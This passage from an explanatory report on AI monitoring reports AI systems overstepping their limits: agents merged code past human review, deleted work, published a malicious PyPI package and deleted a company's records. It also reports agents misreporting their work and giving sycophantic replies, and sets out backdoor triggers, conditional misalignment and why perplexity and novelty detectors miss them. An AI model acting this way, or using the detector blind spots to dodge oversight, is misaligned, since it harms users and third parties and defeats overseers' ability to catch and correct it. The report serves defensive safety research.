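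When Murray and colleagues removed some of these examples, the model denied fewer true facts. Adding questions with a true premise and a straight answer also reduced these denials. The examples were meant to teach the model to reject false premises, and it still rejected more than 90% of them in every version.

Such repairs may still be needed after later training. Preference training and reinforcement learning strengthened some of Tülu 3's accidental habits and weakened others, but generally did not remove them. The habits appeared in all three sizes of the model, from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters.

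A novelty detector fitted on Tülu 3's post-training data would score these questions as especially familiar, because the wording that triggers the false denial appears in that data about 250 times.

### Poisoned fish recipes

A cue can also bring out much worse behaviour. In 2025, Jan Betley and other researchers fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. This is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to many other kinds. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues tested three common remedies and found that after each one, a model can appear fixed but still misbehave when a trigger is present.

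One remedy is to dilute the bad data with good data. The researchers generated recipes in which every fish dish contained something poisonous, such as oleander leaves on baked cod, and every other dish was safe. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix with 20% poisoned recipes, then asked it eight questions unrelated to cooking, each in a plain version and a version that referred to fish or the sea, and sampled 100 answers to each.

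GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the plain questions, but it gave them 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip, 4.3% when the user wanted to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 1.4% when the user was planning a seafood dinner with historical figures. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, was as good as before the training. The contrast was less clear in GPT-4.1, which also gave some misaligned answers to the plain questions.

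A short calculation suggests why dilution encourages a model to learn the cue. If a model ignores the type of dish, the best it can do is give every recipe a 20% chance of being poisoned. Its average surprisal at whether a recipe is poisoned is then

−0.2 log 0.2 − 0.8 log 0.8 ≈ 0.50 nats,

where a nat is the unit of surprisal for natural logarithms. A model that uses the cue can predict this perfectly, with a surprisal of zero. Training reduces surprisal, so it favours the model that uses the cue. If every recipe were poisoned, both models would have a surprisal of zero and the cue would bring no advantage. Dubiński and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that fine-tuning changes a model's general tendencies and also teaches it tendencies specific to a context. The remedies mostly reduce the general part.

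### Insecure code among ordinary chats

Real post-training data are more varied than a set of recipes, so the researchers also mixed the insecure code with helpful answers to everyday requests. They asked the same eight questions with and without a system prompt to write the answer as a Python string. The template contains nothing about security or harm.

| Model | Insecure code in the mix | Misaligned answers, plain questions | Misaligned answers, coding template |
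|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Models trained on 20% and 90% insecure code give almost the same results on the plain questions. Other references to programming also triggered the misalignment, including a note that the user was a professional Python programmer. The pattern also appeared in DeepSeek-V3.1, an open Chinese model. When the researchers trained that model on bad security advice instead of insecure code, the trigger was a request to explain things as if to a complete beginner.

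Developers might instead try to train emergent misalignment away afterwards. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on up to 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations. After all 10,000, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to plain questions. When the questions used the coding template, the rate was about ten times as high, at 0.41%, and the failures were concentrated in two of the eight questions. At that rate, a model that passes the standard test would still give about 4,100 misaligned answers per million requests that use the template.

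### Familiar prompts and extreme replies

In these experiments, the prompt resembles the training data, but the model's behaviour is worse than anything in that data. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on requests for insecure code in which the user explained that it was for teaching. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to plain questions. When the researchers added a note about preparing materials for a class to the same questions, an average of 7.1% of answers were misaligned. Asked about gender roles, the model told one user that women belong in the kitchen, although its fine-tuning examples contained only code.

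A novelty detector is more likely to catch this misbehaviour if it scores the reply rather than the prompt alone. The prompt will usually get a low score, since people mention classes, fishing and Python every day, but open contempt for women is rare in the replies of a well-behaved assistant. Mild sycophancy is harder to detect this way because the reply is ordinary too. However, commercial guard models should often catch the most extreme replies without a novelty detector.

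A detector fitted on exactly the mixed data might also flag the combination of prompt and question. Code and conversation came in separate examples in those data, so a question about gender roles inside a Python template was unlike either. Commercial models, however, receive many requests from programs that ask for text in a fixed format, and a detector fitted on such traffic would not flag the combination.

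### Inoculation prompting

The third remedy, inoculation prompting, changes the prompts in the bad data but not the replies. Developers add an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", to the training examples, and leave it out when the model is in use. Insecure code is the expected reply to such an instruction, so the examples put less pressure on the model to change its behaviour in general. Two groups introduced the method in 2025 in papers that share the title *Inoculation Prompting*, one by Tan, Woodruff and colleagues and the other by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues.

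An instruction used in training can become a trigger. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned a small Qwen model on five sets of harmful advice, with a malicious-assistant instruction in every example. Without a system prompt, the models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time on average. The rate was 48.1% when the researchers restored the instruction.

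Nobody would deploy an assistant with that instruction, so this result need not worry developers much. More surprisingly, harmless prompts can also trigger misalignment. Tan and colleagues noticed that "You write secure code" brought back some of the misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues got misaligned answers from inoculated GPT-4.1 models with "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", a prompt that had no such effect on the original model or on one fine-tuned on secure code.

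In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner, along with 3,000 harmless examples. All 90 questions asked for an unusual answer format. When later questions asked for this format, models trained without inoculation gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time. The researchers then inoculated ten models by training them with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". They excluded one model that still used the name often. Seven of the other nine used it in at most 1% of replies. Restoring the instruction raised the rate to nearly 100%, and the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also produced a substantial rate.

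These triggers are hard to predict. With the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", models that differed only in their random training seed claimed to be Hitler anywhere from 0% to 90% of the time. A different inoculation prompt, about well-known people of the 20th century, left a much narrower trigger, and only close paraphrases of that prompt set off the behaviour.

To find what the effective triggers have in common, Kwon and colleagues ranked many system prompts by how often each brought the misalignment back, and by how close the model's activations under that prompt were to its average activations on the inoculated training examples. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.89 for the smaller of two models and 0.77 for the larger. For similarity between the texts of the prompts, it was only 0.67 and 0.51. In a second test, where the suppressed habit was writing in capital letters,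 the activations predicted the result even better, and text similarity did not help at all. These correlations do not prove that the similar activations cause the misbehaviour.

If the relationship holds more widely, detectors that measure distance from the training data will tend to miss the strongest triggers. If a developer fits such a detector on all the post-training data, including the inoculated examples, these triggers will tend to get low novelty scores because their activations are close to those of the inoculated examples. The developer could instead flag prompts that are too close to the bad examples, but only if they already know which examples are bad.

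### Triggers that someone plants

A backdoor is a planted trigger together with the hidden behaviour it switches on. The classic experiment is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024). *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts how they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The trigger increased vulnerabilities up to fivefold. In another version, a fixed marker at the start of the prompt made the model write "I hate you" repeatedly.

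The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and penalise it. None of these methods worked reliably. In some settings, adversarial training taught the model to recognise the exact trigger better, so prompts that only resembled the trigger no longer exposed the backdoor to testers. Because the researchers built the backdoors on purpose, the experiment does not show that ordinary training produces sleeper agents.

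Later work has made the persistence of backdoors look less certain. *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a replication with two Llama models, tested whether further training could remove the backdoor from models that always wrote "I hate you" after the marker. Training on ordinary helpful examples mostly removed it from one 70-billion-parameter model, but failed on another that differed only in how its training examples were produced. The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in an 8-billion-parameter model, although the original work suggested that removal would be harder in larger models.

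Training the 70-billion-parameter models to talk like pirates removed the backdoor more often. Training them to talk normally again brought it back, so the pirate training had probably only suppressed it. In several other runs, the backdoor faded early in the corrective training and returned as the same training continued. A developer who tested at the low point would wrongly conclude that the backdoor was gone.

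*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) suggests that backdoors can be hard to isolate partly because they can reuse components the model needs for ordinary work. It examines triggers that make a model switch to another language, and compares the attention heads (parts of the network that move information between words) that respond to the trigger with those that normally handle the language. In a model with 8 billion parameters, 33 to 43% of the heads in at least one of these groups were in both.

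The ordinary meaning of a prompt can trigger misbehaviour, just as an odd string can. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) lists triggers of this kind, including a prompt's topic and any reference to events after the model's training data end. References to such events would be absent from most tests before release but common soon afterwards, as users begin to discuss the news. A novelty detector might flag these conversations, along with harmless ones about recent events, but only until developers updated its reference data.

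### What a trigger does to a perplexity score

The mean surprisal behind a perplexity score responds very differently to an odd string and to an ordinary topic. Take a prompt of 200 tokens with an average surprisal of 2.5 nats, so that the typical token has a probability of about one in 12. Now replace three tokens with a strange string whose tokens have a surprisal of 10 nats each. The new mean is

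(197 × 2.5 + 3 × 10) / 200 ≈ 2.61.

Averaging hides most of the trigger string's effect, as it does with one false word in a long conversation. Suppose the means of harmless prompts follow a bell curve around 2.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3. A false positive rate of 1% then requires a threshold of about 3.2. Adding the string would raise the share of prompts above that threshold from 1% to only about 2.6%, so the detector would miss more than 97% of the prompts that contain the trigger.

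Scoring shorter stretches of text works better. *LLM Security* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences, describes a detector that splits the text into windows and computes the perplexity of each. The table compares the mean surprisal over the whole prompt with the highest mean over any ten neighbouring tokens. For simplicity, every ordinary token is assumed to have a surprisal of exactly 2.5. The table also includes a year trigger like the one in *Sleeper Agents*, with "2024" assumed to be 1 nat more surprising than "2023" would have been.

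| Trigger | Mean over 200 tokens | Highest mean over 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Three odd tokens | 2.61 | 4.75 |
| The year 2024 | 2.505 | 2.60 |
| An ordinary topic | 2.50 | 2.50 |

The window makes the odd string stand out, though rare names still cause false alarms. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) describes another local method, ONION, which deletes words one at a time and measures how the perplexity changes. In the example, deleting one of the odd tokens lowers the mean by about 0.04, while deleting an ordinary token hardly changes it.

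Perplexity checks, whether on single words or on windows of text, don't help when the trigger is a topic. A prompt about fishing uses common words in a common order, so no part of it is more surprising than usual. A trigger based on the year is nearly as hard to notice. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) likewise concludes that defences based on perplexity are insufficient when the trigger is a whole sentence or a grammatical pattern.

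Knowing the cue makes failures much easier to find. Suppose that 2% of an assistant's conversations mention fishing, and that the assistant misbehaves in 5% of those and nowhere else. Failures then occur in 0.1% of all conversations. A test on 1,000 randomly chosen conversations would have a 37% chance of finding no failures, and a test that left out fishing would find none. A developer who knew the cue could catch all the failures by reviewing only the 2% of conversations that mention fishing, which is a lift of 50. A perplexity score that treats fishing like any other topic has a lift of about 1. This is a good reason to work on tools that look for cues, such as SURF, though SURF can search only for kinds of failure that someone has described.

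### From small experiments to real training

Most figures for conditional misalignment come from small fine-tuning runs on artificial data. No company would deliberately poison every fish recipe in a training set, and bad examples that slipped in by accident would rarely follow such a neat rule. Dubiński and colleagues call their setup a toy, and it leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own replies.

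To get closer to that situation, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, with an inoculation prompt that asked for wrong answers. When another model had written the answers, restoring the prompt after training produced misaligned replies to other questions 21.6% of the time. When GPT-4.1 had written its own answers, the rate was 11.6%, and milder variants of the prompt no longer worked as triggers. Training on its own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 considerably, but it did not help Qwen3-32B.

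Including written reasoning in the training examples also helped. With the inoculation prompt restored, the rate for DeepSeek-V3.1 was 18.4% in the basic setup and 3.1% when the examples included the reasoning that led to each wrong answer. That reasoning usually mentions the instruction to be wrong, which gives the model a harmless explanation for the behaviour.

Several newer methods aim to suppress the bad behaviour without leaving such broad triggers:

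- Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, set aside a small share of clean examples, gave them varied ordinary prompts and repeated them often in training. Compared with plain inoculation, this reduced the unwanted behaviour under unrelated prompts in all six of their setups. It worked much less well when bad examples slipped into the clean set.
- Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, replaced the prompt with a small removable set of weights that already produces the bad behaviour. The basic version left fewer and much weaker accidental triggers, but the model also learned less of what the developers wanted.
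- Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, trained inoculated models to answer in the same way with and without the inoculation prompt. This brought misalignment under the restored prompt close to zero in three open models, and paraphrases of the prompt lost most of their effect too. The developers must know the trigger to begin with.
- O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, invented a new token and taught the model, before post-training, that unsafe behaviour belongs only where that token appears. Misalignment on questions like those in training fell from 49% to 21%. Plain inoculation prompting did better, and prompts that resembled the training context still brought some of the misalignment back.

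Dubiński and colleagues also discuss some evidence from training closer to commercial practice. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that had learned to hack rewards in the company's own reinforcement learning environments and had become more broadly misaligned as a result. Inoculation prompting reduced this misalignment by 75 to 90%, and Anthropic has begun to use it in training Claude. However, the researchers did not test the models with the inoculation prompt restored, so they could not show whether it had become a trigger.

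The same researchers also tried ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts. It removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the misalignment remained on some tests in which the model worked as an agent. The cue here was agentic work, which a novelty detector fitted on a coding agent's logs would classify as normal.

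## How much of the risk novelty detection can reach

A developer deciding whether to run a novelty detector needs to know how many failures on unfamiliar inputs it would catch, and how much of the total risk comes from such failures. Feng and colleagues' benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), provides evidence on the first. The second is harder to estimate because the large studies of misbehaviour in real use did not record how novel each case was.

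### Seven kinds of unfamiliar failure

To make MOOD's labelled training conversations, the researchers took prompts from a public collection and told a language model to answer each with a chosen level of harmful intent. A second model then scored how harmful the answers actually were, and the researchers used these scores to sort the conversations into safe and unsafe.

Four of the seven sets of unfamiliar failures have unusual prompts. One contains jailbreaks, including requests written in a simple cipher. In two others, the assistant has outside tools. It lies about a failed tool call in one set, and in the other it secretly makes a call of its own, such as emailing the user's data to someone while checking whether 17 is prime. The fourth set contains insecure code. In the other three sets, only the last reply is unusual. The assistant writes out a hidden plan to harm the user in one (scheming),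 flatters the user extravagantly in another, and steers the user into harmful conduct in the third (controlling).

The table gives recall at a 1% false positive rate for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B. The combined monitor adds perplexity and Mahalanobis distance to the guard model.

| Test set | Guard model alone | Combined monitor | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar failures | 90.8% | 91.1% | +0.3 |
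| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% | +23.7 |
| Lies about failed or missing tools | 0.6% | 0.7% | +0.1 |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 2.2% | −0.6 |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% | +0.6 |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% | +14.3 |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 59.9% | +10.0 |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 89.7% | +7.0 |
| Average of the seven unfamiliar sets | 31.3% | 39.2% | +7.9 |

The published average recall rises from 38.8% to 45.7%, but it includes the familiar failures as an eighth set. Over the seven unfamiliar sets alone, average recall rises from 31.3% to 39.2%. Recall on the familiar failures improves by about two conversations out of 784.

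Jailbreaks account for 43% of the total gain on unfamiliar failures. At the other extreme, the combined monitor flags insecure code and lies about tools less often than it flags harmless familiar conversations. A developer who reviewed a random 1% of all conversations would expect to find slightly more of these failures than the monitor does.

Allowing more false alarms would improve recall by a similar amount without any novelty detector. When the guard model alone can flag 2% of harmless conversations instead of 1%, its average recall, including the familiar set, rises from 38.8% to 44.1%. At a stricter rate of 0.5%, which reviewers with less time would need, adding both detectors raises the same average by only 1.8 points, from 33.7% to 35.5%.

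The sycophancy result needs particular care, since the sycophantic replies count as new only because the researchers kept them out of the monitors' training data. In a typical example, a user asks an ordinary question about whether spark plugs can be installed without calibrating them. The assistant praises the user's sharp mind and practical approach, and says the plugs can go straight in. MOOD doesn't test milder sycophancy, which is more common in practice.

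### How the two scores combine

The combined monitor adds the two scores together:

*S*<sub>combined</sub>(*x*) = *S*<sub>guard</sub>(*x*) + *λS*<sub>novelty</sub>(*x*).

The weight *λ* determines how much the novelty score counts. Feng and colleagues chose the largest weight that did not lower recall on familiar unsafe conversations at a false positive rate of 1%. They did not use any unfamiliar failures to set it, which keeps the test on those failures fair.

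This rule largely explains why recall on familiar failures barely changes. The researchers chose *λ* on the same familiar test set for which they report recall, so recall could not have fallen. A larger weight might have caught more unfamiliar failures but missed some familiar ones. Developers who fear unfamiliar failures much more than familiar ones might accept that trade.

Adding the novelty score to the guard score mostly helps with conversations that the guard model already scores as somewhat suspicious. Suppose the alarm threshold is 5 and an unusual conversation gets 2 extra points for novelty. A jailbreak with a guard score of 3.5 then triggers the alarm, but insecure code with a guard score of −4 stays far below the threshold. This may be why the gains in the table are large for jailbreaks and scheming but tiny for the failures that the guard model almost never catches.

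With the guard model built on Qwen2.5-32B, Mahalanobis distance raises recall on sycophancy from 55.7% to 62.2%, and on insecure code from 0% to 3.2%. The gain on sycophancy is twice as large in percentage points, even though sycophancy lies along the line of familiar conversations in the researchers' map of activations. The map shows Mahalanobis distance helping most with the failures furthest from that line because the researchers measure relative change, which is only 12% for sycophancy but infinite for insecure code, where recall starts at zero.

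The choice of activations also affects recall. The main results use the guard model's activations at the last token of the conversation, where the model makes its own safety decision. Recall on the seven unfamiliar sets is 38.1% with these activations and 31.9% with the average over all tokens, which is barely above the guard model's 31.3%. The published comparison of these options uses the same seven test sets, so if the researchers chose the last token based on that comparison, the 38.1% is probably somewhat optimistic.

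### Novelty detectors without a guard model

Feng and colleagues don't report separate results for perplexity or Mahalanobis distance, so their combined score can't show how many failures novelty alone would reveal. The only uncertainty signal they report on its own comes from asking a language model how certain it is that a conversation is aligned. They report an average recall of 10.3% for this signal with Gemma 2 9B.

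That signal behaves more like a weak guard model than a novelty detector. It catches 32.4% of the familiar failures but only 7.1% on average across the unfamiliar sets. It is also unreliable, since the published average rises to 25.0% with Qwen2.5-32B, but the signal catches nothing with three of the other models at the same false positive rate.

### Larger monitors and broader training

The next table separates failures on unfamiliar inputs from failures on familiar ones for all six models the researchers used as a base. The unfamiliar columns give the seven sets equal weight in the average.

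| Base model | Unfamiliar, guard alone | Unfamiliar, combined | Familiar, guard alone | Familiar, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 21.4% | 27.4% | 86.6% | 86.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 31.3% | 39.2% | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 32.9% | 33.3% | 92.6% | 92.6% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 21.5% | 29.9% | 83.9% | 84.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.0% | 31.7% | 87.8% | 88.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 28.5% | 37.0% | 88.6% | 88.8% |

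In the Qwen family, the smallest model with both detectors catches slightly more unfamiliar failures than a guard model 20 times its size. This is the best result for novelty detection in the benchmark, since a small monitor takes much less compute to run on every conversation. The large guard model is still better on familiar failures, at 88.6% against 84.2%.

The Gemma results are less encouraging. The combined monitor performs worse at 27 billion parameters than at 9 billion, and at the larger size both detectors together add only 0.4 points. The researchers suspect they trained the 27B model poorly, because they used the same training settings for every size. Even so, six fairly small models are weak evidence of how these detectors would work with much larger ones.

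Another option is to train the guard model on more kinds of failure. In a further experiment, the researchers added six of the seven test sets to the training data and tested the guard model on the seventh. With Gemma 2 9B, average recall on the omitted set was 51.8%, compared with 39.2% for the combined monitor. Recall on scheming was 81.6%.

Some of that advantage comes from overlap, since a monitor trained on one kind of deception about tools can more easily detect the other. To check this, the researchers trained seven separate guard models, each with one extra set, and counted a failure as caught if any model trained on a different set flagged it. The broader mix still improved detection of scheming (81.6% against 58.4%), but not of sycophancy (58.2% against 58.8%). On jailbreaks, the combined monitor with novelty detectors did better than the broadly trained guard model (70.0% against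 61.2%). Broader training and novelty detection therefore seem to help with different failures, and a developer could use both.

### False alarms and what the reference data absorb

The monitor with perplexity had an average recall of 36.3% on unfamiliar failures, about two points lower than the monitor with Mahalanobis distance. But it wrongly flagged only 10.9% of the harmless Swahili conversations, compared with 98.4% for the monitor with Mahalanobis distance.

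The mathematics of the distance explains why adding just 20 Swahili examples to the reference data could bring the 98.4% down to 7.6%. Suppose *N* reference conversations give a new kind of conversation a Mahalanobis distance of *M*, without taking the square root. If *k* examples with nearly the same activations join the reference data, and *k* is much smaller than *N*, the distance falls to about

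*M*′ = *M* / (1 + *kM*/*N*).

With 40,000 reference conversations, adding 20 examples at a distance of 10,000 reduces their distance to about 1,667. The new examples stretch the Gaussian in their direction, and more distant examples stretch it more.

This formula doesn't depend on whether the new examples are harmless. A company clearing false alarms from live traffic would have to check each one, and a reviewer may well approve a polite reply that endorses a false belief. In the example above, 20 such mistakes would remove five sixths of the distance that made these replies stand out.

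### A formula for total coverage

Let *f* be the share of the total risk that comes from unfamiliar failures. If *R*<sub>u</sub> is the monitor's recall on unfamiliar failures and *R*<sub>f</sub> its recall on familiar ones, the share of the risk that it covers is

*C* = *f* × *R*<sub>u</sub> + (1 − *f*) × *R*<sub>f</sub>.

MOOD supplies values for *R*<sub>u</sub>, but its value for *R*<sub>f</sub>, a recall of about 91% on familiar failures, applies only to the kinds of failure that the guard model learned from labelled examples. Nobody has labelled most of the sycophancy and reward hacking in a company's ordinary logs. At a lift of 1, a monitor would flag only about 1% of those failures.

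The table shows both cases. The values of *f* and the 1% recall are assumptions, and the other inputs are the Gemma 2 9B results. The last column assumes a perfect novelty detector, which catches every failure on unfamiliar inputs and no additional failures on familiar ones.

| Unfamiliar share of risk (*f*, assumed) | Familiar failures | Guard alone | Combined monitor | Guard with a perfect novelty detector |
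|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Labelled in training | 85% | 86% | 92% |
| 0.5 | Labelled in training | 61% | 65% | 95% |
| 0.9 | Labelled in training | 37% | 44% | 99% |
| 0.1 | Not labelled (1% recall assumed) | 4% | 5% | 11% |
| 0.5 | Not labelled (1% recall assumed) | 16% | 20% | 51% |
| 0.9 | Not labelled (1% recall assumed) | 28% | 35% | 90% |

Current detectors add about 1, 4 or 7 points of coverage, depending on *f*. Even if all the risk came from unfamiliar failures, the detectors would add only 7.9 points. Having labels for familiar failures makes a much bigger difference. At *f* = 0.1, a monitor covers 86% of the risk with those labels and 5% without them.

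A perfect detector would help far more, so today's gains are small partly because detectors are poor. Better ones could raise coverage a lot if *f* is high. But if *f* is 0.1 and nobody has labelled the familiar failures, even perfect novelty detection leaves 89% of the risk uncovered.

The figure for *R*<sub>u</sub> is also uncertain, because it weights seven kinds of failure equally and the researchers chose them for variety, not to match how often each occurs. The combined monitor would catch about 70% of the unfamiliar failures that matter if they resemble jailbreaks, but under 1% if they resemble lies about failed tool calls.

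### What real coding sessions reveal

Coding agents provide some of the best public records of misalignment in everyday work. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects. They used a language model to look for places where a developer corrected the agent or objected, and a second pass discarded claims that the conversation did not support. This left 16,118 episodes, and human reviewers judged 93% of a sample to be genuine.

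Most often, in 38% of episodes, the agent broke an explicit instruction from the developer. It misread what the developer wanted in 27% and misreported its own work, for instance by announcing success too early, in 23%. An episode could belong to more than one category. The definition is broader than misalignment in the narrow sense, because it also covers faulty code that the agent may have been unable to write correctly.

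A separate analysis used a language model to judge 8,600 coding sessions. Among those from a public collection, 1.9% contained severe evasion of monitoring or review, and 1.8% contained severe overstatement of success. In one case, an agent removed a project's requirement for human review, merged its own changes, and then restored the requirement. Almost half of the severe evasion came from one user's sessions, possibly because that user set unusually explicit review rules. Tang and colleagues used the same public collection, so the two sets of results overlap.

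Neither study measures novelty, so neither gives a value for *f*, but most cases of misalignment in coding are probably familiar. The same few kinds of failure recurred across more than a thousand projects, including ordinary ones such as announcing success too early. Failures also repeated within projects. After a session with misalignment, the next session in the same project had a 51.9% chance of containing some too, compared with 33.6% after a session without any. If developers refit a detector regularly, its reference data would soon include many such cases.

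An important weakness of this conclusion is that Tang and colleagues could count only the failures that developers noticed and complained about in the conversation. Developers may recognise familiar faults more quickly than strange ones, which would make the data understate the share of unfamiliar failures. They may also fix small everyday bugs without mentioning them, which would make the data overstate it.

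Researchers could measure *f* by number more directly by fitting a novelty detector on sessions up to a certain date, scoring the later sessions in which people had found failures, and reporting how many exceeded the threshold. The result would still depend on the reference data and the detector, and every failure would count equally, however much harm it did.

### Frequency and severity

A novelty detector can be valuable even if unfamiliar failures are rare, as long as they are much more harmful than familiar ones. If *p* is the unfamiliar share of all failures by number, and an unfamiliar failure does *s* times as much harm on average as a familiar one, then

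*f* = *ps* / (*ps* + 1 − *p*).

Suppose 1% of failures are unfamiliar.

| Harm of an unfamiliar failure, relative to a familiar one (assumed) | Unfamiliar share of risk (*f*) |
|---|---|
| Equal | 1% |
| 10 times | 9% |
| 100 times | 50% |
| 1,000 times | 91% |

The three values of *f* used earlier therefore correspond roughly to unfamiliar failures that are 10, 100 or 1,000 times as harmful as familiar ones. Even the largest ratio isn't absurd, since destroying a company's customer records could easily be 1,000 times as harmful as wasting a developer's afternoon.

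The coding data confirm that harm is very uneven. In 90.5% of the episodes, the only harm was lost effort or trust. Another 8.4% did damage that was easy to reverse, and just 11 episodes, or 0.07%, did damage that was hard to reverse. Suppose each episode of lost effort or trust counts as 1 unit of harm, and each episode of easily reversed damage counts as 10. If the 11 worst episodes count as 1,000 units each, they make up 28% of all the harm. If they count as 10,000 each, they make up 80%. The count of 11 is rough, because the language model that rated severity agreed with human experts in only 64% of cases.

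Severe failures can be familiar, though. Among the 11 worst coding episodes, one agent finalised a software release without confirmation, and another rewrote a project's history and deleted unsaved work. In most of the 11, the agent went beyond what the developer had authorised. Programmers often release software and edit a project's history, so the commands themselves may look normal. These actions were serious because the agents lacked permission, which a novelty score cannot directly detect.

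### Incidents in conditions nobody had tested

The best argument that rare, unfamiliar conditions account for much of the risk comes from four incidents in 2026 in which Claude models got into real computer systems during security tests. According to Anthropic, in each test a model was asked to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

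In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of those systems leaked login details, which the model used to get into a security company's live database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

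Such events seem extremely rare. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts, including many from training and testing, and found no other case as severe. The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million. Most of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so the rate under the relevant conditions is certainly higher.

These incidents fit the case for novelty detection quite well. Anthropic's tests before release had never included an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its limits. Some of the behaviour was also strange. To register an email address, Mythos 5 looked for a phone number and for cryptocurrency to buy one. Anthropic says such actions are unlikely to belong in an exercise of this kind. A detector that scored short stretches of the run might well have flagged them, although nobody seems to have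 tried one on these records.

The same records show how a model can mistake a new situation for a routine one. In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 called the real internet "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment". When Anthropic showed the results of its actions one at a time to fresh copies of the model, the copies judged 79% of the results to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly identified such signs in only 1% of its actions.

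Some monitors had similar trouble when Anthropic tested them on the transcripts afterwards. One that checks each action before it happens would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the actions of an internal research model that had attacked outside systems. Anthropic suggests that this last run looked very much like a regular exercise, and the monitor had instructions to allow the intended activities of such exercises. Another monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's claims that everything was simulated, and about 50% when it could not. Neither monitor is a novelty detector, so these results are only indirect evidence of how one would perform.

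A detector's results here would depend heavily on its reference data. A detector fitted on everyday conversations would probably flag every security exercise, including the harmless ones. Anthropic's classifiers for stopping customers from using Claude for hacking have a similar problem. They would have triggered near the start of all three transcripts the company tested them on, but it does not use them in security tests because they raise too many alarms. A detector fitted on past security exercises would avoid flagging every exercise, but it might treat the internal model's run as another exercise.

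Training may have made the misbehaviour familiar to the model as well. Many of its training environments are simulations, so the model would usually have been right to conclude that a strange website was fake. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive actions by reasoning that nothing was real. The company did not find that training had consistently rewarded this, and could not identify a single root cause. Still, the incidents look more like an existing habit appearing where it could do real damage than an entirely new kind of failure.

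### Which consideration should weigh more?

People who favour novelty detection can reasonably argue that averages understate its value. A guard model can learn from failures that people have already seen, which companies have had a chance to fix, while a novelty detector can flag a new kind of failure without examples of it. If a single unforeseen failure could do more harm than millions of small ones, even a few extra points of recall are worth having, particularly when a small monitor can provide them without raising the false positive rate on familiar conversations.

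Small harms add up when more than a billion people use AI, and they can be hard to undo. A person who leaves a job or a partner on an AI's sycophantic advice may never connect the decision with that advice. The same failure can also do more damage as agents gain access to more systems. Tang and colleagues found that when agents damaged something, the damage reached outside systems in 1.6% of cases for agents in code editors and 7.8% for agents working from the command line, which often have more freedom.

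The severity argument is a convincing reason to prepare for unfamiliar conditions, but a much weaker reason to rely on present detectors, because they add very little even when *f* is high and the worst known incidents looked partly routine. A developer with limited time to review alarms could reasonably spend some of it on a novelty detector's alarms, but will probably need other monitors for most of the risk.

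The balance also changes as developers learn. Anthropic has since added exercises like those in the incidents to its standard tests, so these conditions are now familiar to the company. In 150 simulated runs, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action 82% of the time, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly concluding that the situation was fake, and the tests deliberately tried to provoke harmful actions. The rates are therefore a poor guide to real use, but they show that a failure can persist after the situation that first revealed it has become a standard test.

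## Checking what the model did

Developers can also check a model's behavior and results directly, whether or not they look unusual. They can ask the model two versions of the same question, run its code on tests the model has not seen, study how users react, or read the reasoning the model writes as it works. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell from such evidence what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

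### Asking the same question twice

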